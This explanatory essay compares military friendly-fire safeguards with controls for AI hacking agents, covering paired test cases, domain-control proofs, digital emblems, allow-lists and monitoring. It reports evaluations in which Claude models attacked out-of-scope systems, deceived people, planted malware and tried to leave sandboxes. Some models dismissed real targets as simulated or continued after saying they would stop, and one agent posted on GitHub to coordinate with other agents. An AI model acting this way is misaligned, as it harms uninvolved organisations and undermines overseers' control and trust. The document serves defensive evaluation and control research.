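Random advice measures over-reliance directly, because it contains no information and people should ignore it. In two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, then received random advice from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both. They were less willing to change their minds about a civilian than about an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to make them spare a target than attack one. When their first choice had been wrong, they were less confident and more willing to change their answer.

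Designers sometimes choose to let a system produce many false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that systems for finding underwater mines flag objects liberally to avoid missing a mine. Operators may then lose trust in the system and stop using it, so they would also miss its correct warnings.

Expectations affect people even without an aid. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 targets each. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they identified more people as hostile but did not detect significantly more real enemies. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, although this effect was marginal. The warning seems to have affected their willingness to call someone hostile more than their ability to recognise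 an enemy.

People may also treat an unknown identity as a hostile one. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 people across five experiments whether a pilot should bomb an enemy target if this would also kill a bystander. According to Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), about a quarter of Americans supported the strike when the bystander was a civilian, compared with 53 percent when the bystander was unidentified. These were hypothetical choices rather than soldiers' decisions, but they are a good reason for identification tests to accept "unknown" as an answer and record separately what people do after giving it.

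### A test for AI agents

A test for agents could use the same principles by placing each agent in situations where a plausible target is the wrong one, and pairing each situation with a nearly identical one in which the target is permitted.

| Case | Forbidden version | Permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | The agent finds a site whose name differs from its target's by one letter | The site belongs to the target and is on the scope list |
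| Reassigned address | A listed address now leads to another organisation's machine | The address still leads to the assigned machine |
| Expired permission | The authorisation ends before the agent finds a way in | The authorisation is still valid |
| Dead target | The assigned machine goes offline, but similar machines nearby still respond | The organisers move the target and announce its new address |

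The organisers would own every machine, so an error would harm nobody. Each forbidden version would contain enough information for a careful agent to discover the problem, such as a new owner's name on the reassigned machine. In half the runs, the agent would also have a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. Comparing the two halves would show how many attacks happen because the agent has no acceptable way to fail.

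The test needs a permitted version of each case as well as a forbidden one, because an agent that refused to do anything would pass every forbidden case. The fairest score is the share of pairs in which the agent acts on the permitted target and leaves the forbidden one alone. An agent that attacks everything gets half the individual cases right but none of the pairs, and one that tosses a coin for each target gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

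Scores should depend on what the agent does, so testers could record the most serious action in each run, on a scale from opening a public page to reading private data to changing or deleting something. An agent's statements help explain why it acted, but they are a poor guide to whether it will act. Anthropic asked its research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 answers the model indicated that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those it continued its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan.

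High failure rates can be detected in a few runs. If an agent attacks the forbidden target in 30 percent of runs, ten runs have a 97 percent chance of revealing the problem. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs of each case without a failure. That is expensive if the runs are as long as the real incidents, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Shorter runs would cost less but might miss errors that appear only after an agent has been failing for hundreds of actions. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents working together.

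### A replication and its main weakness

Anthropic has run a test of this general kind. It built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

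If each model had 150 runs (the published description is unclear), the 95 percent intervals are about 75 to 87 percent for Mythos 5, 24 to 39 percent for Opus 5 and 26 to 41 percent for Mythos 5.1. The improvement since Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two newer models could easily be.

The models' ranking changed considerably in a second set of tests, which used coding tasks that the models could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain them.

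| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 5 in one test and much worse in the other, so a single combined score would hide how much their performance varied. Good results in a few scenarios are also weak evidence of how a model would do in an untested one.

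These percentages come from situations that an AI auditor created while trying to draw out bad behaviour, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise outside tests. At a failure rate of 31 percent, there would be about three severe actions in 10,000 sessions if such conditions arose in one session in 1,000, and about 300 if they arose in one in ten.

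The more serious problem is that the exercise was a simulation. In 76 percent of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severe actions only when they said the environment was fake. They were right that it was fake, and they may have had good evidence, since an AI model had written the messages from the supposed humans.

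The test therefore cannot fully distinguish between an agent that attacks only when it has good reason to think nobody will be harmed and one that uses the idea of a simulation as an excuse. Both would fail the test, but only the second would be likely to attack a real company. The newer models' lower rates are still encouraging, because these models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation and less likely to do serious harm when they did conclude this.

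Testers could reduce this problem by putting some decoys on the real internet, with real domain registrations and consenting people who answer messages. An agent that called such a system simulated would be wrong. The organisers would still own the decoy, so an agent might correctly guess that they had set it up, but it would have no evidence that they had allowed it to attack.

A test must also be able to detect the behaviour it looks for. When Anthropic simulated part of a real attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, all eight production models it tested scored zero. The exercise could have been too hard or too obviously artificial, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. This makes the zeros more informative, although they do not rule out attacks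 in a more realistic setting.

### Whether a lucky hit should count

An agent can also reach the right target by a bad method. Suppose it searches for its target's name, attacks the first site it finds, and the site happens to belong to the exercise. A test that scores only the result would count this as a success, but the same method could lead the agent to attack a real company with the same name.

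Philosophers have long asked whether a belief that is true by luck counts as knowledge. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies their answers to weapons. In one of her examples, a soldier sees a person receiving help from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion is correct, but the charity also treats fighters, so the soldier has no good grounds for it.

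A well-grounded belief can also be true only by luck. In another example, a soldier in a tank relies on a surveillance feed that has always been accurate. An enemy secretly replaces it with a false one showing civilians in front of a building, and by coincidence there are civilians there. The soldier's belief is true and reasonable, but it would have been the same if the street had been empty. Philosophers call this a Gettier case.

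Robert Nozick argued that knowledge has to track the facts. On his account, a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Paired cases test for something similar in an agent's behaviour. The forbidden version shows whether the agent stops when the target is wrong, and the permitted version shows whether it acts when the target is right. An agent that found the right target only by luck would pass the permitted version and fail the forbidden one.

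Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate (it hits), adroit (it shows skill) and apt (it hits because of the skill). A gust of wind can carry a bad shot to the bullseye, making it accurate but not apt. On this view, an agent's correct decision should count towards its reliability only if its checking explains why the decision was correct. Repeated runs help to show whether it does. The research model that recognised a real company and stopped its attack was right to stop, but it rarely stopped when Anthropic re-ran it from the same point.

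One objection is that testers may not be able to tell how an agent reached its decision, especially if its written reasoning is misleading. Reliabilism, another theory Devitt discusses, partly avoids this problem. It holds that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can explain the process. For example, people can trust a thermometer after checking its readings against known temperatures. Testers can therefore judge an agent by its record over many varied cases. But a process is reliable only under particular conditions, so testers have to choose cases that resemble the agent's real work.

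A careful agent can also be unlucky. If someone forges a scope list well enough to pass every reasonable check, an agent that follows it may attack a stranger without having been careless. Any count of harm should include that attack, but not a careless agent's lucky hit on the right target. The lucky hit is more worrying when testers are predicting what an agent will do next, because the agent's method works only when there is no stranger to hit by mistake.

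## Which military safeguards carry over to software agents

Most military safeguards against friendly fire have a counterpart in software, and a few work better there. For example, a network's owner can block every connection that isn't on an approved list, but nobody can keep every unapproved aircraft out of the sky. Other safeguards work worse in software because they depend on friendly forces carrying equipment or following a shared plan. The outsiders whose systems AI agents attacked in 2026 could do neither, because they did not know that a test was under way.

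### Asking for proof

Encrypted IFF sends a challenge that only a friendly transponder should be able to answer. The closest equivalent on the internet is proof of domain control, which website owners already give when they apply for a security certificate. The certificate issuer chooses a random value and asks the applicant to put it in the domain's public records or in a file on the website. Only someone who controls the domain can do this, and an old answer is useless because the value changes each time. A client could post a value in the same way for every domain it wants tested, and the software that runs the agent could check for it before the first attack.

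The method resembles IFF, except that it marks the targets to attack instead of those to spare. A broken IFF transponder can get a friendly crew killed, but if a client's website fails to show the value, the test is only delayed. Bystanders are protected without needing equipment or knowing about the exercise. The check would have protected the real company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked because of its name, since nobody there would have published the value.

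A company can control a domain name without owning every server it points to. Its customer-support page, for example, may run on a server that another firm owns and shares among many customers. The company would pass a check that it controls the domain, but its permission would not cover that server. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide by security practitioners, therefore tells testers to confirm that the client owns the listed addresses before attacking them. When another company hosts the client's systems, testers need that company's permission too.

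A signed scope document is evidence of authority. It lists the targets, permitted actions and dates, and the client signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Software can then detect whether anyone has altered the document, but not whether the client mistyped an address before signing.

| Check | What a valid result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | The aircraft has a friendly transponder with current codes | Whether an aircraft that does not reply is hostile |
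| Proof of domain control | The client controls the name at that moment | Who owns the machine, and what the agent may do to it |
| Signed scope document | The client approved these targets, actions and dates | Whether the list is right, and whether the client had the power to approve it |

Existing technology can provide the lower two checks for software agents. It is harder to establish whether the client has the authority to give permission, as two human testers discovered in Iowa.

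### Permission to enter someone else's building

On 11 September 2019, police arrested Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn inside the Dallas County Courthouse. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired their employer, the security company Coalfire, to test its security. The two men set off an alarm and showed the deputies their authorisation papers, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a statement from the testers' side. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and had them charged with burglary, insisting that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test.

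The parties also disagreed about what the state had approved. The testers said in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the state had authorised physical tests at five locations. The court administration said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not "forced entry into a building", the Associated Press (2019) reported that September. A law firm hired by the court found that the contract language was ambiguous and that there were misunderstandings about whether the testers could enter courthouses after business hours, the Associated Press (2019) reported in October.

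A clearer contract could have settled what the state had approved, but it could not have settled Leonard's objection. The client was a state body and the building was a county courthouse, so the client might have lacked the power to let the testers in, even if their papers were genuine and they were honest.

The legal outcome did not establish who could authorise the testers' work. The county attorney dismissed the remaining trespass charges, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). In January 2026 the testers accepted $600,000 to end their lawsuit against the county and the sheriff. They said the settlement confirmed that their work was authorised, but a settlement is not a ruling. Leonard still said their actions were illegal.

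Two days before the arrest, the testers had apparently entered another county's courthouse without anyone noticing. The lack of objections was not evidence that they had permission, just as a lack of complaints is not evidence that an agent had permission to break into a server.

An agent can verify a signature, but it usually cannot tell whether the signer had the right to approve an attack. People have to establish that before the test by asking who owns, runs and hosts each system. The agent also needs a way to reach someone who can answer later questions. De Mercurio and Wynn could explain themselves to the deputies, but a company that an agent attacks sees only unexplained traffic. Testers could include a contact address in the agent's requests, but this would warn the client's defenders and make the test less realistic.

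### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem that would let anyone planning a cyberattack check whether a system belongs to a protected medical or humanitarian service. It would serve the same purpose as the red cross on a hospital roof, which shows pilots that the laws of war protect the building but does not identify the hospital's servers.

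The ICRC began the project in 2020 and later chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes how it works:

1. A hospital issues an emblem, which is a signed statement listing its protected domain names or internet addresses, with a start date and an expiry date.
2. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement confirming that the signing key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can limit which addresses the emblems cover and how long they last.
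3. A would-be attacker obtains the emblem and checks its signature, dates and endorsements. The check gives one of eight results, from an unsigned emblem to one endorsed by an authority the attacker trusts.

No central body would approve the digital emblems. D'Cunha and Vignati, advisers at the ICRC, explain that this follows the practice for physical emblems, where each competent authority decides when and how to display them. Anyone using an AI agent would therefore have to choose which authorities the agent should trust.

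The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) contains the group's draft requirements. One requirement is that a target must not be able to detect that someone has checked its emblem. Otherwise, military hackers would avoid checking, because a check would warn the target of an attack. Security testers have less reason to hide, and would benefit from a record showing that their agent had looked for an emblem. The draft allows whoever checks to keep such a record.

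A cryptographic signature makes an emblem hard to forge, but someone can still misuse a genuine one. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how an army could make one of its own computers look protected by giving it a hospital's marked address or sending its traffic through a marked computer. The paper proposes secure hardware that would create a fresh proof inside the protected computer each time it opened an encrypted connection, adding about 144 milliseconds.

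But to be sure which computer produced the proof, the attacker must first break in and run a program there. That may be acceptable to military hackers who planned to break in anyway. For an agent that has strayed outside its scope, breaking in would itself be the wrong it was trying to avoid. Even then, a failed check would not prove that the computer was unprotected, because someone might have interfered with the proof, just as a missing IFF reply does not prove that a target is hostile.

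Misuse may also be hard to discover. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that a drone might spare a marked target without its operators ever finding out, so they would have no chance to investigate whether the mark was legitimate. Undiscovered misuse matters much less in a security test, since a tester who spares a falsely marked computer loses only a possible target.

The emblem could also expose its users by showing criminals which systems belong to hospitals. The IETF draft acknowledges this risk and requires emblems to be removable. In Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), the ICRC's Laurent Gisel replies that some people might have had similar fears in 1864, but that marking military ambulances made them safer. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because armies had their own ambulances and could gain from mutual restraint,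 whereas a criminal demanding a ransom has no such reason to spare a hospital.

The emblem's greatest limitation for AI agents is its coverage. It is for medical and humanitarian services, so an ordinary business or a volunteer who maintains open-source software would not qualify. The IETF group's charter currently requires a domain name, which some protected systems lack, although ADEM also accepts internet addresses. Some eligible organisations may also be unable to afford the emblem, whose cost is still unknown.

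The emblem is also years from general use. Linker (2026) reports in *The Digital Emblem* that a prototype had its first test with NATO in a 2025 military exercise. The ICRC presented a prototype publicly in July 2026 and expects several more years of testing. States would then have to add the emblem to the laws of war, either by amending an annex to a 1977 protocol or by negotiating a new protocol.

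Once a recognised emblem exists, agents could use it easily. Opus 4.7 responded to a simple banner refusing access, so an emblem might also influence a model. More usefully, the network software around an agent could check for emblems and block connections to marked systems, however the model responded to them. Unmarked systems would still need another form of protection.

### Corridors and allow-lists

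The network equivalent of an air corridor is an allow-list, which names the addresses a computer may contact. Software at the edge of the network blocks traffic to all other addresses.

A corridor protects aircraft only if pilots stay in it and gunners know where it is. An allow-list is stronger in this respect because it blocks connections to any system not on it, even if the agent has concluded that it has permission. Bystanders don't have to do anything, because the list excludes them by default.

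An allow-list needs to be accurate. The software should check names as well as addresses, because an address can change hands or serve many websites. The two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 were exempt from the entry rule, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. Similarly, an unrecorded exception to an allow-list could leave a tester believing that a network is sealed when it is not.

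An allow-list of addresses also does not limit what an agent does at each one. The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, many of which are available on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. An allow-list that included GitHub would have let the agents post there as well as download. The institute found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

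The list therefore has to distinguish between downloading a tool and publishing something. This is hard over an encrypted connection, because the filter may detect which site the agent contacts but not what it does there. A simpler solution is to copy the necessary tools into the exercise beforehand and block GitHub entirely.

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and UK AISI both tightened their network controls. Anthropic now wants hacking tests to run without internet access by default, connected only to the model, and wants testers to verify this before every evaluation. It also wants testers to ask the model to try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report how it got out. UK AISI is adding to its hacking exercises the detailed network controls that it says all its other tests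 already had. Its staff must now justify any internet access.

These measures depend on the software that enforces them. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment in 2026 through a previously unknown flaw. An allow-list can stop an agent from connecting to an unlisted system by ordinary means, but a capable hacking agent may find a way to bypass it.

### What to do about an unknown target

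The safest default for an attacking agent is to treat an unknown system as off limits, as under a "weapons tight" order. The agent's target check needs to be able to return "unknown" as well as "permitted" and "forbidden", and the agent has to treat "unknown" as "forbidden" until somebody provides evidence of permission. Software can apply this rule more consistently than a frightened gun crew can.

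Waiting usually does little harm in a security test. A server the agent can't identify will probably still be there the next day, whereas an unidentified missile may hit within a minute. If the agent never learns who owns the server, and so never tests it, the organisers lose some information about what the agent can do.

Defending a network is different, because an attack may spread while the agent waits. Suppose a laptop shows possible signs of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Disconnecting it by mistake would waste one hour of its user's work, while leaving an infected laptop connected would waste 1,000 hours of the organisation's. Disconnecting it is worthwhile if the chance of infection is above about 0.1 percent. The agent should therefore act on weak evidence, much as a carrier's defenders treat an approaching unknown aircraft as hostile.

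That calculation holds only if the harm falls on the organisation's own laptop and someone can reconnect it quickly. It does not justify a counterattack on the apparent source, which may be another victim. By default, a defensive agent can therefore isolate its own organisation's ordinary machines on suspicion, but must leave outsiders' machines alone unless it has positive evidence that it is authorised to act on them. Equipment such as a hospital ventilator needs a stricter rule even though the hospital owns it, because disconnecting it could endanger a patient.

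### Reading back, acting in stages and stopping

In close air support, aircrew repeat target details to the controller so that he can catch mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2001, repeating the wrong coordinates would not have revealed the error, but converting them into a distance from the controller might have, because he would probably have noticed a distance of zero.

An agent's read-back should also include more than the address. Before contacting a new machine, the agent could state which line of the scope document permits the contact. A separate program could then look up the machine's owner and check both the owner and the cited line against the signed document. Opus 4.7 would have had no line to cite for the real company's website. Claude Mythos 5 could not have named a permitted target for its malicious package either, since anyone could install it.

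A program can also divide an attack into stages and require more evidence at each successive stage. The agent might first look up who owns a machine without contacting it, then open its public page, log in, read private data and finally change something. The protection depends on where the program places the strictest check. A check before changes would have stopped Opus 4.7 from deleting a user account, but preventing it from copying private messages would have required a check before it entered the system.

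Repeating the scope at each stage would also help keep reminders from losing their effect. But the agent should not decide whether it has passed the check. An agent that has already concluded that a stranger's website belongs to the exercise would probably reach the same conclusion again.

People and machines also need a permitted way to stop. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Developers can give a software agent a command that ends an impossible task without penalty. When Anthropic's research model had this option soon after losing its target, it always quit.

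Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it, and UK AISI is adding similar checks. These checks make an agent less likely to look for a target elsewhere, but it still needs a way to stop, because a target that works when the test begins may fail a few hours later.

### Time for a human decision

How well human approval of an attack works as a safeguard depends on what the approver can find out. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and systems for time-critical defence would be exempt.

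ARI argues that an operator with less than this minimum time may approve whatever the machine recommends. It also wants the minimum to make human involvement the norm, so that a fully autonomous attack is an exception commanders must choose for a particular mission.

Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. This flexibility is useful because the right amount of time differs between a missile defence battery and a slow-moving drone. But because "appropriate" is undefined, commanders have no clear point at which supervision has become meaningless.

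One objection to a five-second rule is that crews with much more time still attacked the wrong targets. By the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The captain of the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds, and the B-1 crew in Afghanistan had about 20 minutes. Five seconds could still be useful as a minimum, which is how ARI proposes it, but these cases show that it is far from sufficient.

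Extra time before firing helps when people use it to get new evidence. In 2003, officers at another Patriot battery examined the flight data for a supposed missile before deciding whether to fire. It was a plane, and its American pilot survived. Five seconds might be enough to read a speed on a screen, but not to ask another headquarters about friendly aircraft.

ARI's exemption for time-critical defence might also waive the pause in cases where even a short one could help. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an order to prepare the launchers caused an automatic launch that nobody had separately approved. A five-second hold might have let the tactical director see what was about to happen. But Patriot was defending against ballistic missiles, so the exemption would probably have applied.

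Having a person approve every action a software agent takes would be impractical. Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 tool calls before it reached the real company, and approving each one in five seconds would have taken two and a half hours. A person who approves that many routine commands will soon stop reading them carefully. It would be better to require approval before the agent enters any new system, and to let the reviewer take as long as necessary. The reviewer should see the scope document and the ownership record, since the agent's explanation may contain the mistake.

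The test also has to allow for the time an agent spends waiting for approval. If the clock keeps running during the wait, or the target shuts down after 24 hours, the agent may fail the task because it asked for permission. The organisers should pause the clock during the wait and keep the target running.

Live monitoring takes less staff time than an approval rule because people get involved only when something looks wrong. Anthropic has built a monitor that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. UK AISI is introducing monitoring designed for its evaluations because its general security system detected the attacks only after they had begun. Unlike an approval rule, which stops the agent at every new system by default, a monitor can miss an attack.

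### An agent that disregards the answer

Military identification systems depend on their users not wanting to kill their own side. They mostly work by giving crews better information, which helps only if the crews act on it. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when it had written in its notes that the target was a real person outside the exercise, so an emblem or a more accurate ownership record would probably not have stopped it.

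Whether a safeguard works on a software agent depends on what enforces it. A scope document in the prompt works only if the agent obeys it. If network software uses the same document to block everything outside the scope, the agent's willingness to obey matters much less. UK AISI now says testers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and should restrict in advance what it can do.

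Armed forces also use training and discipline to deal with people who ignore the rules. Punishment after an attack has no obvious equivalent for agents, but developers can change how they train the next model. Anthropic suspects that the 2026 attacks came partly from training tasks that rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

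The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the real attacks. Anthropic had already tried to remove such tasks in April 2026, when it stopped changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair or review. Some flawed tasks stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about them as false alarms.
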